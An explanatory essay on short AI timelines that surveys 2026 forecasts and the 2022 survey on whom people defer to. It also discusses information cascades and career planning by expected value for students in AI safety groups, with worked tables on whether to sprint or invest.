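# Short AI Timelines and the Career Choices of Students in AI Safety Groups

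## What are short AI timelines, and what do forecasters now expect?

A person's AI timelines are their estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. Someone with short timelines thinks very powerful AI is likely to arrive within a few years, though people differ on what counts as very powerful and how many years count as short. Most career plans assume several decades of work. Many members of university AI safety groups, which are concerned with keeping advanced AI from causing catastrophe, doubt they have that long, and some plan their studies and work accordingly.

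Nikola Jurković entered Harvard with a median forecast of 20 years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an even chance that it would arrive within that time. By senior year the median had dropped to 3 years, and it later rose to 5. A new student with a 20-year median can finish a degree and a doctorate and still expect about a decade of work before the median date. If the median is 3 years at graduation, a doctorate started then would still be unfinished when that date came. Jurković chose courses and a major with the shorter forecasts in mind.

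AI safety student groups teach their members about AI risk, train them and steer them towards work on it. Much of this happens in reading courses and study programmes, and organisers rarely write their own material. In *Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, a guide from early 2025, a participant in an organisers' workshop suggested using material from BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, and ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills needed for safety research. Some members also do research under graduate students. Members usually then apply to a full-time programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with research mentors, or the Astra fellowship. Jurković estimates that in Boston alone more than 100 students are considering a career in the field.

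These students often discuss careers in terms of career capital and direct work. Career capital is anything that increases what a person can achieve later, such as skills, credentials, contacts and savings. Direct work is work meant to reduce AI risk now. Most choices about degrees and jobs involve giving up some of one for some of the other. How much to give up depends on when AI arrives, because career capital is useful only if there is time left to use it. It also depends on leverage, which is how much good a given effort would do if AI arrived at a particular time.

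### What is supposed to arrive

AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, but nearly every forecaster draws the line in a different place. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which looks distinct from the valley but has no clear edge for the hikers who walk into it. Ord thinks we are already entering the cloud. In February 2026, a piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems already qualify as AGI, and Ord thinks its bar is too low but debatable.

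For planning, Ord prefers the threshold of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the global rate of technological progress or making half of all people permanently unemployable. Plans that would produce results only after that point are likely to be badly disrupted, so the date of transformative AI matters more to a student than the date when a system is first called AGI.

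Many forecasts of short timelines rely on automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI, with little or no human work. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, divides this path into milestones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an Automated Coder as an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place at roughly the point where a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A still later one is top-expert-dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

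### Why a forecast is a spread

A single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is among the best-known advocates of short timelines, and Ord reproduces his March 2026 probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

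The curve is lopsided because arrival cannot happen in the past, while an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for any length of time, so the late tail can be very long. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, gave the Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. He put half his probability in the first three and a half years and another 40% in the four decades after that.

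Ord worries that listeners who hear "four years" will take it to mean three to five. Something similar happened with *AI 2027*, a detailed story of a rapid AI takeoff by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later.

### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

The forecasts in the table come from people in very different positions. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers working on catastrophic risk answered a survey before the private Summit on Existential Security. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a standing panel in April and May. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave his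 view in a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically perform, and full AGI as one that can also achieve feats such as devising new scientific theories. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

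| Forecaster | What is to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| The same | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, as reported by The Decoder | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| 59 safety leaders, February 2026 | AI able to do over 90% of 2025 job roles better and more cheaply than people | 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2033 (median answers) |
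| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| The same institute's experts | The same | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

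The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so they are earlier than a forecast of what will actually happen if a slowdown is at all likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI existed, under a definition that also caps the running cost at five times that of equivalent human labour. Its experts gave only an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Their 2050 median is conditional on AGI arriving by then, as are their 25% chance by 2039 and 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive before 2100 moves the median to the later 2050s.

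The safety leaders' timelines were more varied and longer than their reputation suggests. Only 22% gave AGI even odds by 2030, though 73% did so by 2035. Several said their definition included manual jobs such as construction, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

Most of the change in short-timeline forecasts came in a single week of November. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had spent months inside Anthropic studying how much the company's AI was speeding up its research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3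 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' labour. AI systems improve with more training compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows at its old pace, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the total rate. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the boost to labour must be the square of the boost to algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a boost of about ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. If acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year.

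Lifland and colleagues had published a forecast less than three months earlier in which even the most aggressive model put the probability of a speed-up of this size by November at under 4%. That is a good reason to revise the model, and also a reason not to be too confident in the revised version. They posted the new forecast in a hurry, warned of possible errors and named the METR report as the largest single influence on it. Readers outside Anthropic and METR cannot check most of what that report is based on.

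Erdil's disagreement with Kokotajlo is narrower than it looks in the table. Both think AI is improving fast, but they disagree about how likely a software-only singularity is. This is a feedback loop in which AI systems, working with a fixed stock of chips and data, find improvements that make them better at finding the next ones, compressing roughly ten years of progress into a few months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, because he does not think present evidence shows that the loop would last long. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Without the loop, progress depends on new chips and data, which moves the median out to Erdil's 2040.

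Who ends up in each group also explains part of the gap between their forecasts. Someone who thinks AGI is a long way off has little reason to spend a career on its dangers, so a gathering of safety leaders will lean toward early dates whether or not those dates are right. Researchers who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and do not attend. Company leaders have a commercial interest in making their products seem promising, though they also see unreleased systems first. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). At the other end, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at academic AI conferences, once in 2022 and again in 2023, in work that Forethought reproduces. These researchers' collective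 80% interval ran from years to centuries, but their estimates shortened by about 30% in the year between the surveys.

The short forecasts also don't amount to many separate opinions. Forecasters read one another, and even the best informed often defer, meaning they move towards another person's view out of trust, without judging the arguments. In August Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up programmers gain from AI, compared with working without it, was doubling every five months. The survey data suggested something closer to three and a half months, but he chose a longer figure partly because two colleagues whose judgement he respects thought it was longer. His independent impression, the view he would hold from the arguments alone, would presumably have been shorter.

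### How one forecast has fared

The organisers' guide from early 2025 quoted Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. It put 19% on 2025, 19% on 2026 and 12% on 2027, with smaller amounts in each later year, so the median was the end of 2027. By December 2026 no system could do 99% of remote jobs, and the two years that had been given a combined 38% were almost over.

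This is mild evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast, which put 38% on those two years and so 62% on what happened. A more cautious forecaster who had put only 5% on them would have given 95% to what happened, so the outcome favours the cautious forecaster by about 1.5 to 1. The quoted figures may also have been out of date, since by April 2025 he and his co-authors already thought 2027 was the most likely year and had medians later than that.

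A student who had taken the distribution at face value could have updated it by removing 2025 and 2026 and rescaling the remaining 62% to 100%. The median would then be 2032, with a 19% chance for 2027. Kokotajlo's own forecast changed differently because new evidence kept arriving. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027.

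Other forecasters have also changed their timelines. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) plots repeated forecasts by named people, with their definitions roughly matched. Most people moved their forecasts to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, and several of the best known, including Jurković, moved theirs later during 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. A student who based a plan on the median forecast from any one of those years would have wanted to change it within about twelve months.

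Forecasters who expect slower progress have a worse record than this one on what AI systems can do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Advances the leaders had promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours, with 80% success. A model passed three hours on May 8, before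 the panel had finished answering.

Todd's tests were mostly near-term and measurable, such as benchmark scores and company revenue. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or economic output by now, and there has been none. Benchmark progress has been faster than nearly everyone forecast, but AI able to take over almost all remote work, the event whose timing Kokotajlo's old distribution forecast, has not yet arrived.

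## Where do students in AI safety groups get their timelines?

Working out an AI timeline from scratch would mean studying machine learning, modelling how fast computing power and algorithms improve, and checking the result against existing forecasts. Very few students do this. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who state a timeline have formed an independent impression. The rest defer to people they trust.

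Clarke told a reader that other people's arguments count towards an independent impression if you find them convincing. A student who reads the case that AI will soon automate AI research and is persuaded by it has formed an independent impression, while one who accepts the conclusion because METR's engineers accept it has deferred to them.

Another reader warned that when somebody clever says AI is a few years away and gives technical reasons, listeners may think the reasons persuaded them when it was the speaker's confidence. Listeners also hear only some of the relevant arguments, because a person arguing for short timelines may leave out the best counterarguments or not know them.

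People also mean different things by deferring. Suppose a student thinks AGI by 2030 is 90% likely and a respected forecaster says 70%. The student's estimate falls if they adopt the forecaster's figure, but rises if they count the forecaster as one more person who thinks AGI by 2030 is likely.

Owen Cotton-Barratt has written about deference in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and whose donors fund much of AI safety. He separates deferring about facts from deferring to authority. A patient defers to a doctor about facts because the doctor knows more, while an employee defers to a boss's authority by carrying out a plan as agreed, even if another looks better. Cotton-Barratt thinks that effective altruists use authority too little, and that leaders who are reluctant to ask people to go along with a plan end up pressing them to believe in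 it instead.

A student group can unintentionally confuse assuming a timeline with believing it. An organiser might reasonably ask everyone on a course to assume that AGI will arrive by 2030 and plan accordingly. Cotton-Barratt is comfortable with events that announce such assumptions in advance and don't pressure participants about what they believe. But after eight weeks of planning for 2030, a member may come to believe in that date even though nobody on the course gave any evidence for it.

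### The 2022 survey

Clarke worried about people deferring to others on timelines without saying so. Someone who hears twenty people give short timelines may count them as twenty independent judgements, when everything the community knows about the subject may come from the same ten or so people. Clarke expected this to make people overconfident and lead them to think the question was nearly settled. Friends who talk to each other a lot would also converge on similar dates for no good reason.

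In October 2022, at Daniel Kokotajlo's suggestion, Clarke asked users of two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Ninety-one people answered the survey.

The two most common answers were the respondent's own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. The next most common were Kokotajlo, alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Each of these four got at least roughly twice as many mentions as anyone lower on the list.

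Clarke also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order a little but not the general picture. Some of the named people held closely related views, so Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster, together with Cotra's 2020 forecasting report, and Yudkowsky and MIRI in another.

Clarke had expected less variety in the names and fewer people relying on themselves. Clarke had also expected people to give more weight to Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, and to surveys of AI researchers. Clarke didn't think the low weight on the surveys was a problem, since many of the researchers had given inconsistent answers and forecasting AGI isn't their job. Clarke also concluded that anyone who talked to many people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than one might think.

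The survey only loosely supports the idea of ten people. A few names dominated, but there was a long tail, and Clarke suspected that some people in the tail were themselves deferring to those at the top. The survey couldn't check this because it asked only for names, not how much weight respondents gave each person or why.

The large number of respondents who named themselves is also doubtful. They had to decide how much thought makes a borrowed view their own, and people in these circles take pride in having their own views. One respondent later admitted to having been too eager to claim an inside view, meaning a view built on one's own model of the subject. This person actually had some strong intuitions, a lot of confusion and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had still reached them indirectly.

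The respondents were volunteers from two forums, so they may not represent even those forums, let alone student groups. The answers are also four years old. They show how a community like this one can form its timelines, but they are weak evidence of whom students follow in 2026.

### Ten friends and one source

A simple calculation shows why the source of students' views matters. Suppose a student thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that AGI will arrive by 2030, and then ten friends each say that it is likely.

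To update, the student multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. The ratio is how many times more probable the friend's remark would be if AGI were coming by 2030 than if it weren't. Suppose it is 2 for each friend. If all ten reached their views independently, the student multiplies by 2 ten times, so the odds go from 1:4 to 1,024:4, a credence of about 99.6%. If all ten are repeating the same forecaster, there is only one piece of evidence, so the student multiplies by 2 once. The odds become 2:4, and the credence rises to 33%.

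| Independent sources behind the ten friends | Student's credence in AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

The student hears the same ten remarks in every row, so the student can tell which row applies only by asking the friends where they got their views.

This kind of mistake grows as people pass it on. A student who has wrongly reached 99.6% tells a newcomer that short timelines are nearly certain, and the newcomer counts this as an eleventh opinion. This is an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it, and each new believer looks like further evidence. *Dangers of deference* (2022) adds that the problem is worse when people choose whom to trust by how many others already trust them.

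A belief spread by a cascade can still be true. One of Clarke's readers recalled asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they thought AI was about to pass a particular milestone. They said that smart people they trusted thought so. The reader asked a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the dozen opinions had provided little more evidence than one.

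### A chain of deference

Cotra, the outside forecaster whom respondents named most often in 2022, later started deferring to others. In 2020 her median for transformative AI was 2050, according to a discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. In early 2025 she wrote that her timelines had become much shorter, mainly because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take a person a few hours. She had paid for a set of tests of such agents, expecting AI to master them in two to three years, and it now looked like taking one to one and a half.

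She also wrote that she now deferred heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and at Redwood Research, a non-profit that does AI safety research. They understood the arguments she considered most important and had far more practical experience with the newest AI systems than she did. She gave less weight to staff at AI companies, who in her view had the most practical experience but seemed to think less rigorously about the arguments, and some of whom had predicted AGI for dates between 2020 and 2025.

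One piece of evidence pointed the other way. Cotra had expected AI assistants that could book flights and do simple shopping to arrive before AI could do hour-long programming tasks, but they hadn't. She was unsure whether this meant high test scores would have less effect on the real world than optimists thought. She largely went along with the people around her, who thought the evidence didn't matter much.

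Cotra deferred well, because she said whom she was following, why, and on which points, but her deference still makes it hard to count independent opinions. She has since joined METR's technical staff, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed her in October 2025. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast also relies heavily on METR. A student who finds that Cotra, METR and the AI Futures Project agree has therefore found fewer than three independent opinions.

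Deference also makes people slow to change their minds. As *Dangers of deference* points out, people who take an opinion on trust don't get the detailed reasoning behind it, so they can't tell how new evidence should change it. In 2025 Cotra knew which of her expectations had failed, but someone who had copied "2050" from her could not have known that quick progress on hour-long tasks was a reason to drop it. They would have had to wait until they heard through other people that she had changed her mind.

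### The case for deferring

The case for deferring is still strong. On most questions, someone has better judgement than you, and the less you know about a field, the worse you are at spotting your own errors in it. Combined forecasts also tend to beat individual ones, including those of clever people who expect to do better.

A university freshman, who also wrote *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* (2026), took this reasoning nearly to its limit in a companion post on deference. The student asked how likely a beginner was to form a more accurate view than Kokotajlo or Cotra, who had spent thousands more hours on the question. Choosing between forecasters seemed just as hopeless, since each had presumably already considered any objection the student could raise to the others' views. So the student half-jokingly considered assigning a different forecaster to each face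 of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the resulting timeline.

Rolling a die to choose a forecaster is a poor method even for a student who is set on deferring. If three faces stand for forecasters who give AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and three for forecasters who give it 10%, the student ends up with one figure and ignores the other. Averaging the six forecasts gives 35% and uses what all six forecasters know.

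The student gave up the die for a different reason, which was that there is no neutral way to defer. Choosing superforecasters gives weight to a good record of prediction, while choosing the heads of AI companies gives weight to inside information, so either choice involves a judgement about the subject. The student decided that blind deference encourages groupthink and leaves people unable to update. It also makes surveys and prediction markets less reliable for everyone else, since these depend on participants thinking independently. Endless reasoning about whom to trust had been a way to avoid learning about AI, though it had felt rigorous and humble.

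*Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* concludes that a student probably can't out-predict Kokotajlo but should know why the experts believe what they do, because useful research depends on that understanding. This seems right, and it makes predicting accurately a smaller part of the reason to think about timelines. A student who studies the arguments may keep the same estimate but will know what would change it.

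Cotton-Barratt similarly recommends that newcomers defer to experts in fields with agreed ways of measuring progress, while staying curious about why the experts are right. He is more doubtful about deferring in fields without such agreement. AI forecasting has good measures of what systems can do now but no settled method for using them to predict when AGI will arrive, so a student has more reason to trust METR's measurements than anyone's median forecast.

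Humility doesn't obviously favour the safety community's experts either. *Reasons I’ve been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI* considers the idea that even experts should give weight to widespread disagreement. Most people haven't engaged with the arguments, but the fact that they haven't bothered to is some evidence against them. On this view, a student should also count the many economists, engineers and AI researchers who expect AGI much later. The sceptics' recent record of underestimating AI progress weakens this argument.

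### Timelines and belonging

Some critics worry more about what the group rewards than about whom students trust. The most serious charge is that AI safety circles treat belief in near AGI as a sign of being serious. Cotton-Barratt describes how this could happen unintentionally. Senior people like to find that a junior has independently reached their view, because it suggests good judgement, so the junior has a reason to adopt the view and present it as their own. A student applying to a programme whose staff have short timelines would have the same incentive.

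The field's close social ties make this more plausible. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that funders and researchers live and work in a handful of buildings in a few cities, and that many have friends and partners in the same offices. A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for much of the training, including MATS and ARENA. The article argues that people in such a bubble can mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest of these donors, so the criticism comes from a publication with ties to the field.

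The evidence that it happens with timelines is anecdotal. One participant in an online discussion said it is hard to pull people out of the belief that "AGI is coming", even in long conversations about the weaknesses of the forecasting models. An advocate of research into raising human intelligence recalled suggesting it to more than five funders in and around AI safety, who all replied that it didn't matter because timelines were short. Another of Clarke's readers described "anti-deference", in which members dismiss sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and may become more confident in short timelines because Marcus disagrees.

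If the charge is true, it further weakens the evidence in the worked example. Suppose group norms are so strong that each friend has a 90% chance of saying AGI by 2030 is likely if it is coming, and an 80% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125 instead of 2. Ten friends' opinions, even if otherwise independent, raise the student's probability from 20% to only about 45%.

Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, reports that a friend compared the community's talk about AI to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but loops. Valentine guessed that by 2028 people would have pushed their dates a little later and would still be saying that AGI was just around the corner. If that happened, Valentine argued, they should stop and reconsider their focus on doom. So far the comparison only partly fits the record. Dates that moved later in 2025 moved earlier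 again in 2026 after AI systems had measurably improved, as one would expect if people were following the evidence.

The community's defenders also have some good points, including that a close-knit field works quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that publishing at even the fastest conferences takes about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Another defender argues that in effective altruism, low-status people mostly defer to high-status people, who try to differ from one another. If so, people would be less likely to mistake the same evidence, repeated back to them, for confirmation. But Kokotajlo gives weight to the views of colleagues he respects, and Cotra to those of engineers at METR and Redwood, so people at the top don't keep their views separate.

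The published models sometimes give later dates than people mention at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a student who got a timeline at one of those parties might lengthen it after reading the forecasts.

### How MATS answers the worry

Training programmes have faced the complaint that they produce researchers who merely repeat their mentors. Ryan Kidd of MATS responded in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). MATS tells its scholars to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how their mentor sees the problem without treating that view as settled. A month into the in-person programme, each scholar must submit a plan that names the threat their research addresses and explains how the work would help. Seminars present opposing views, and scholars from different research groups share housing and discussion groups. Several scholars have changed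 mentors when their interests diverged.

A commenter objected that beginners already rely too much on one another and learn too little from experienced people, so discouraging deference could make things worse. Kidd replied that the field would fill up with naive, overconfident people who repeat old mistakes if nobody absorbed the experts' models, but would get stuck in its existing ideas if everybody absorbed them and stopped there. MATS therefore selects people who can learn from mentors and then makes them defend their assumptions to their peers.

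This is a sensible design, but Kidd describes what the programme does without measuring whether scholars end up thinking more independently. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) recounts another mentor's discouraging experience. The mentor has worked with newcomers at several programmes, including MATS, and watched many of them go round workshops asking established experts what was important and what to work on. The mentor tried to get them to see that they were copying a consensus, but never worked out how.

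MATS is also a late stage to deal with the problem. Only 10% of its scholars in 2023 were undergraduates, so most students in university groups form their first timelines well before they encounter any of these safeguards.

### Saying whom one defers to

The simplest remedy, as Clarke's title recommends, is for people to be clear about whom they are deferring to when they give a timeline. They can say that they follow Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most, or that they put their own numbers into her model after half an hour's thought and got 2030. It is also useful to say that they have no view and don't know whom to trust. People who ask for a timeline should also ask how the other person arrived at it.

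*Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends that anyone who updates on other people's opinions also share the probability they held before doing so. The student in the worked example could say "20% on my own reading, and 33% after hearing about METR's work". A friend who has already taken METR into account can then use only the first figure. One forecaster does something like this in the discussion of Toby Ord's essay for Forethought, giving probabilities closer to their own view than to their view after deferring to others, to avoid starting a cascade.

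Students who defer to others on timelines can still be open to argument. They can say what would make them stop trusting their source, such as a run of failed predictions or a visible error in its reasoning. When challenged, they can refer the challenger to that source instead of pretending to have worked out a defence themselves. This only works in a group where "I'm deferring to METR on this" is a respectable thing to say, and organisers can encourage that by saying it first.

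Students can sometimes decide without adopting anyone's timeline. Someone choosing between two summer programmes, for example, may prefer the same one whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2045.

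## How can a student plan when the arrival date is uncertain?

Many choices do depend on the date, and a student has to make them without knowing it. The usual method is to compare plans by their expected value. The student lists a few possible arrival dates, gives each a probability, and estimates how much good each plan would do if AI arrived then. A plan's expected value is the sum of those estimates, each multiplied by the probability of its date:

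expected value = P(date 1) × impact if date 1 is right + P(date 2) × impact if date 2 is right + …

A plan that helps only in an unlikely future can still be the best choice if it would do enough good in that future. Two students with identical timelines can also choose different plans, because one could do useful work next month and the other needs years of training.

### Kidd's exercise

In early 2023 Ryan Kidd of MATS noticed that many newcomers to AI safety were adopting short timelines and dropping everything for research that might pay off quickly. Kidd thought many of them had too little skill or research experience to make much difference if AGI really did come soon. Instead of telling them what to do, Kidd gave them an exercise, which appeared as *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. Argmax is the mathematical term for the option that scores highest,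 and the tilde means "roughly". The exercise has four steps:

1. Write down your credences, or probabilities, for AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. Write down the plan you would follow if you were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each of the three plans would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe.
4. Weight each plan's impact by your credence in its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

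The dates were then about 4, 9 and 19 years away. One commenter, who put most of the probability on the next five years, asked why Kidd hadn't chosen 2024, 2026 and 2028. Kidd replied that the dates were a reasonable spread given opinion in the community, and that anyone could pick different ones. A student planning at the end of 2026 with the same intervals would use roughly 2030, 2035 and 2045.

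Read literally, the last step scores each plan only by what it would achieve if AGI arrived at the time the plan was designed for. In the table, a student has scored every plan for every arrival time, using invented units of impact.

| Plan | AGI in 2030 (40%) | AGI in 2035 (35%) | AGI in 2045 (25%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply for safety jobs now | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.85 |
| Train for two years, then do safety work | 2 | 10 | 12 | 7.3 |
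| Spend ten years building a new research field | 0 | 4 | 20 | 6.4 |

If the student scores each plan only on its own date, the ten-year plan scores highest with 5 points (25% of 20), against 3.5 for training and 1.6 for applying now. If the student counts all three dates, training scores highest because it does fairly well in two futures and has some value in the third. Kidd allows for this by suggesting that people blend elements of their three plans, and notes that some research for short timelines is also good preparation for longer ones.

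Kidd cautions that someone who is risk averse about their impact may not want the plan with the highest expected value if it has a large chance of achieving nothing, as the ten-year plan does here. They could instead choose a plan that achieves something whichever arrival date turns out to be right, or require a minimum impact for the earliest date.

Kidd also warns against adjusting the credences to justify a plan one already prefers. A student who wants to stay at university could easily do this just by moving ten points of probability from 2030 to 2045. Writing the credences down first, as the exercise requires, makes such a change easier to notice.

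Students should change their plans as evidence arrives, but they should not be able to predict the direction of the change. Someone who expects to have shorter timelines next year should shorten them today. A commenter pointed out in 2023 that people's timelines kept getting shorter, and that planners should allow for the possibility that they had updated too little. That advice would have been wrong in 2025, when several well-known forecasters moved their dates later, and right again in 2026.

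The commenters also pointed out that the method leaves out the value of what a student could learn along the way. A student who plans as if certain of the arrival date has no reason to learn more about it, or about how useful they would be in other futures. But some plans are worth following partly for what the student learns from them. A summer research project, for example, shows a student whether they are good at research, which changes the estimated impact of every later plan. One commenter therefore advised people who expect to be great researchers in ten years, but have never tried research, to do an internship before committing to graduate school.

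It is harder to say how long a student should keep exploring. Another commenter applied a rule from the mathematics of choosing among options that appear one at a time, which is to explore for the first 1/e of the available time, about 37%, and then commit. With a median of 15 years until dangerous AGI, that allows five to six years of exploring. But if the commenter also counted four years already spent as a software engineer, the total became 19 years, with only about three years of exploring left. Counting a computer science degree as well left less than one. The rule also assumes a known deadline, and nobody knows when dangerous AGI will arrive.

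Small differences in expected value shouldn't decide a student's plan. One reader imagined a person who would have eight times as much impact in a long-timeline world but thinks short timelines are seven times as likely. Planning for long timelines then has the higher expected value, by 8 to 7. The reader suspected that working every day for a future one doesn't expect would cause enough inner conflict to cancel that advantage. The estimates are also far too rough to distinguish 8 from 7.

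### Sprint or invest

The freshman who considered choosing a forecaster by rolling a die also worked through a simplified version of this choice in 2026. In it, timelines are either short or medium, with a 50% chance of each. The student can sprint, by learning machine learning full-time and trying to contribute to alignment research as soon as possible, or invest, by staying in school, building foundations and perhaps helping the field to grow.

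With short timelines, the sprint produces 5 units of impact, because the student contributes something despite starting behind more experienced people. The investment produces none, because everything changes before it has an effect. With medium timelines, the sprint produces 2 units, because the student has used up time and money without gaining deep foundations, and the investment produces 50.

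- Sprint: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5
- Invest: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25

Investing is about seven times better, even though it fails completely half the time. If the student raises the probability of short timelines to 80%, investing is still better, at 10 to the sprint's 4.4. The two options are equal when 5p + 2(1 − p) = 50(1 − p), where p is the probability of short timelines. This simplifies to 5p = 48(1 − p), so p = 48/53, or about 91%. The freshman thought that anyone 91% confident about something so uncertain should worry about being that confident.

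Investing beats sprinting by 48 units if timelines are medium, and sprinting beats investing by 5 units if they are short. The two choices are therefore equally good when the odds of short timelines are 48 to 5. With other numbers, the break-even odds are still the ratio of the two advantages.

The freshman said the numbers were made up and that readers should use their own. The next table changes the original numbers one or two at a time.

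| Change to the example | Sprint, at even odds | Invest, at even odds | Sprint wins if short timelines are more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 25 | 91% |
| Investing achieves 2 with short timelines, not 0 | 3.5 | 26 | 94% |
| Sprinting achieves 15 with short timelines, not 5 | 8.5 | 25 | 76% |
| Investing achieves 10 with medium timelines, not 50 | 3.5 | 5 | 62% |
| Investing achieves 10 with medium timelines and 2 with short | 3.5 | 6 | 73% |
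| Investing achieves 10 and sprinting 8 with medium timelines | 6.5 | 5 | 29% |
| Investing achieves 10 with medium timelines, sprinting 15 with short | 8.5 | 5 | 35% |

The result depends mostly on the figure of 50, which has to be an average over everyone who makes such an investment, including those whose plans come to nothing. If a successful plan achieves 50 but only one in five succeeds, the right number is 10, and the break-even point drops from 91% to 62%. Some forecasters in late 2026 assign more than a 62% probability to AI research being fully automated within a few years, so with the lower break-even point, existing disagreements about timelines would change the decision.

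Raising the 0 to 2 is reasonable for a student who runs a safety group or does part-time research while studying. This change matters little in the original example, but it matters more when the gain from investing is smaller.

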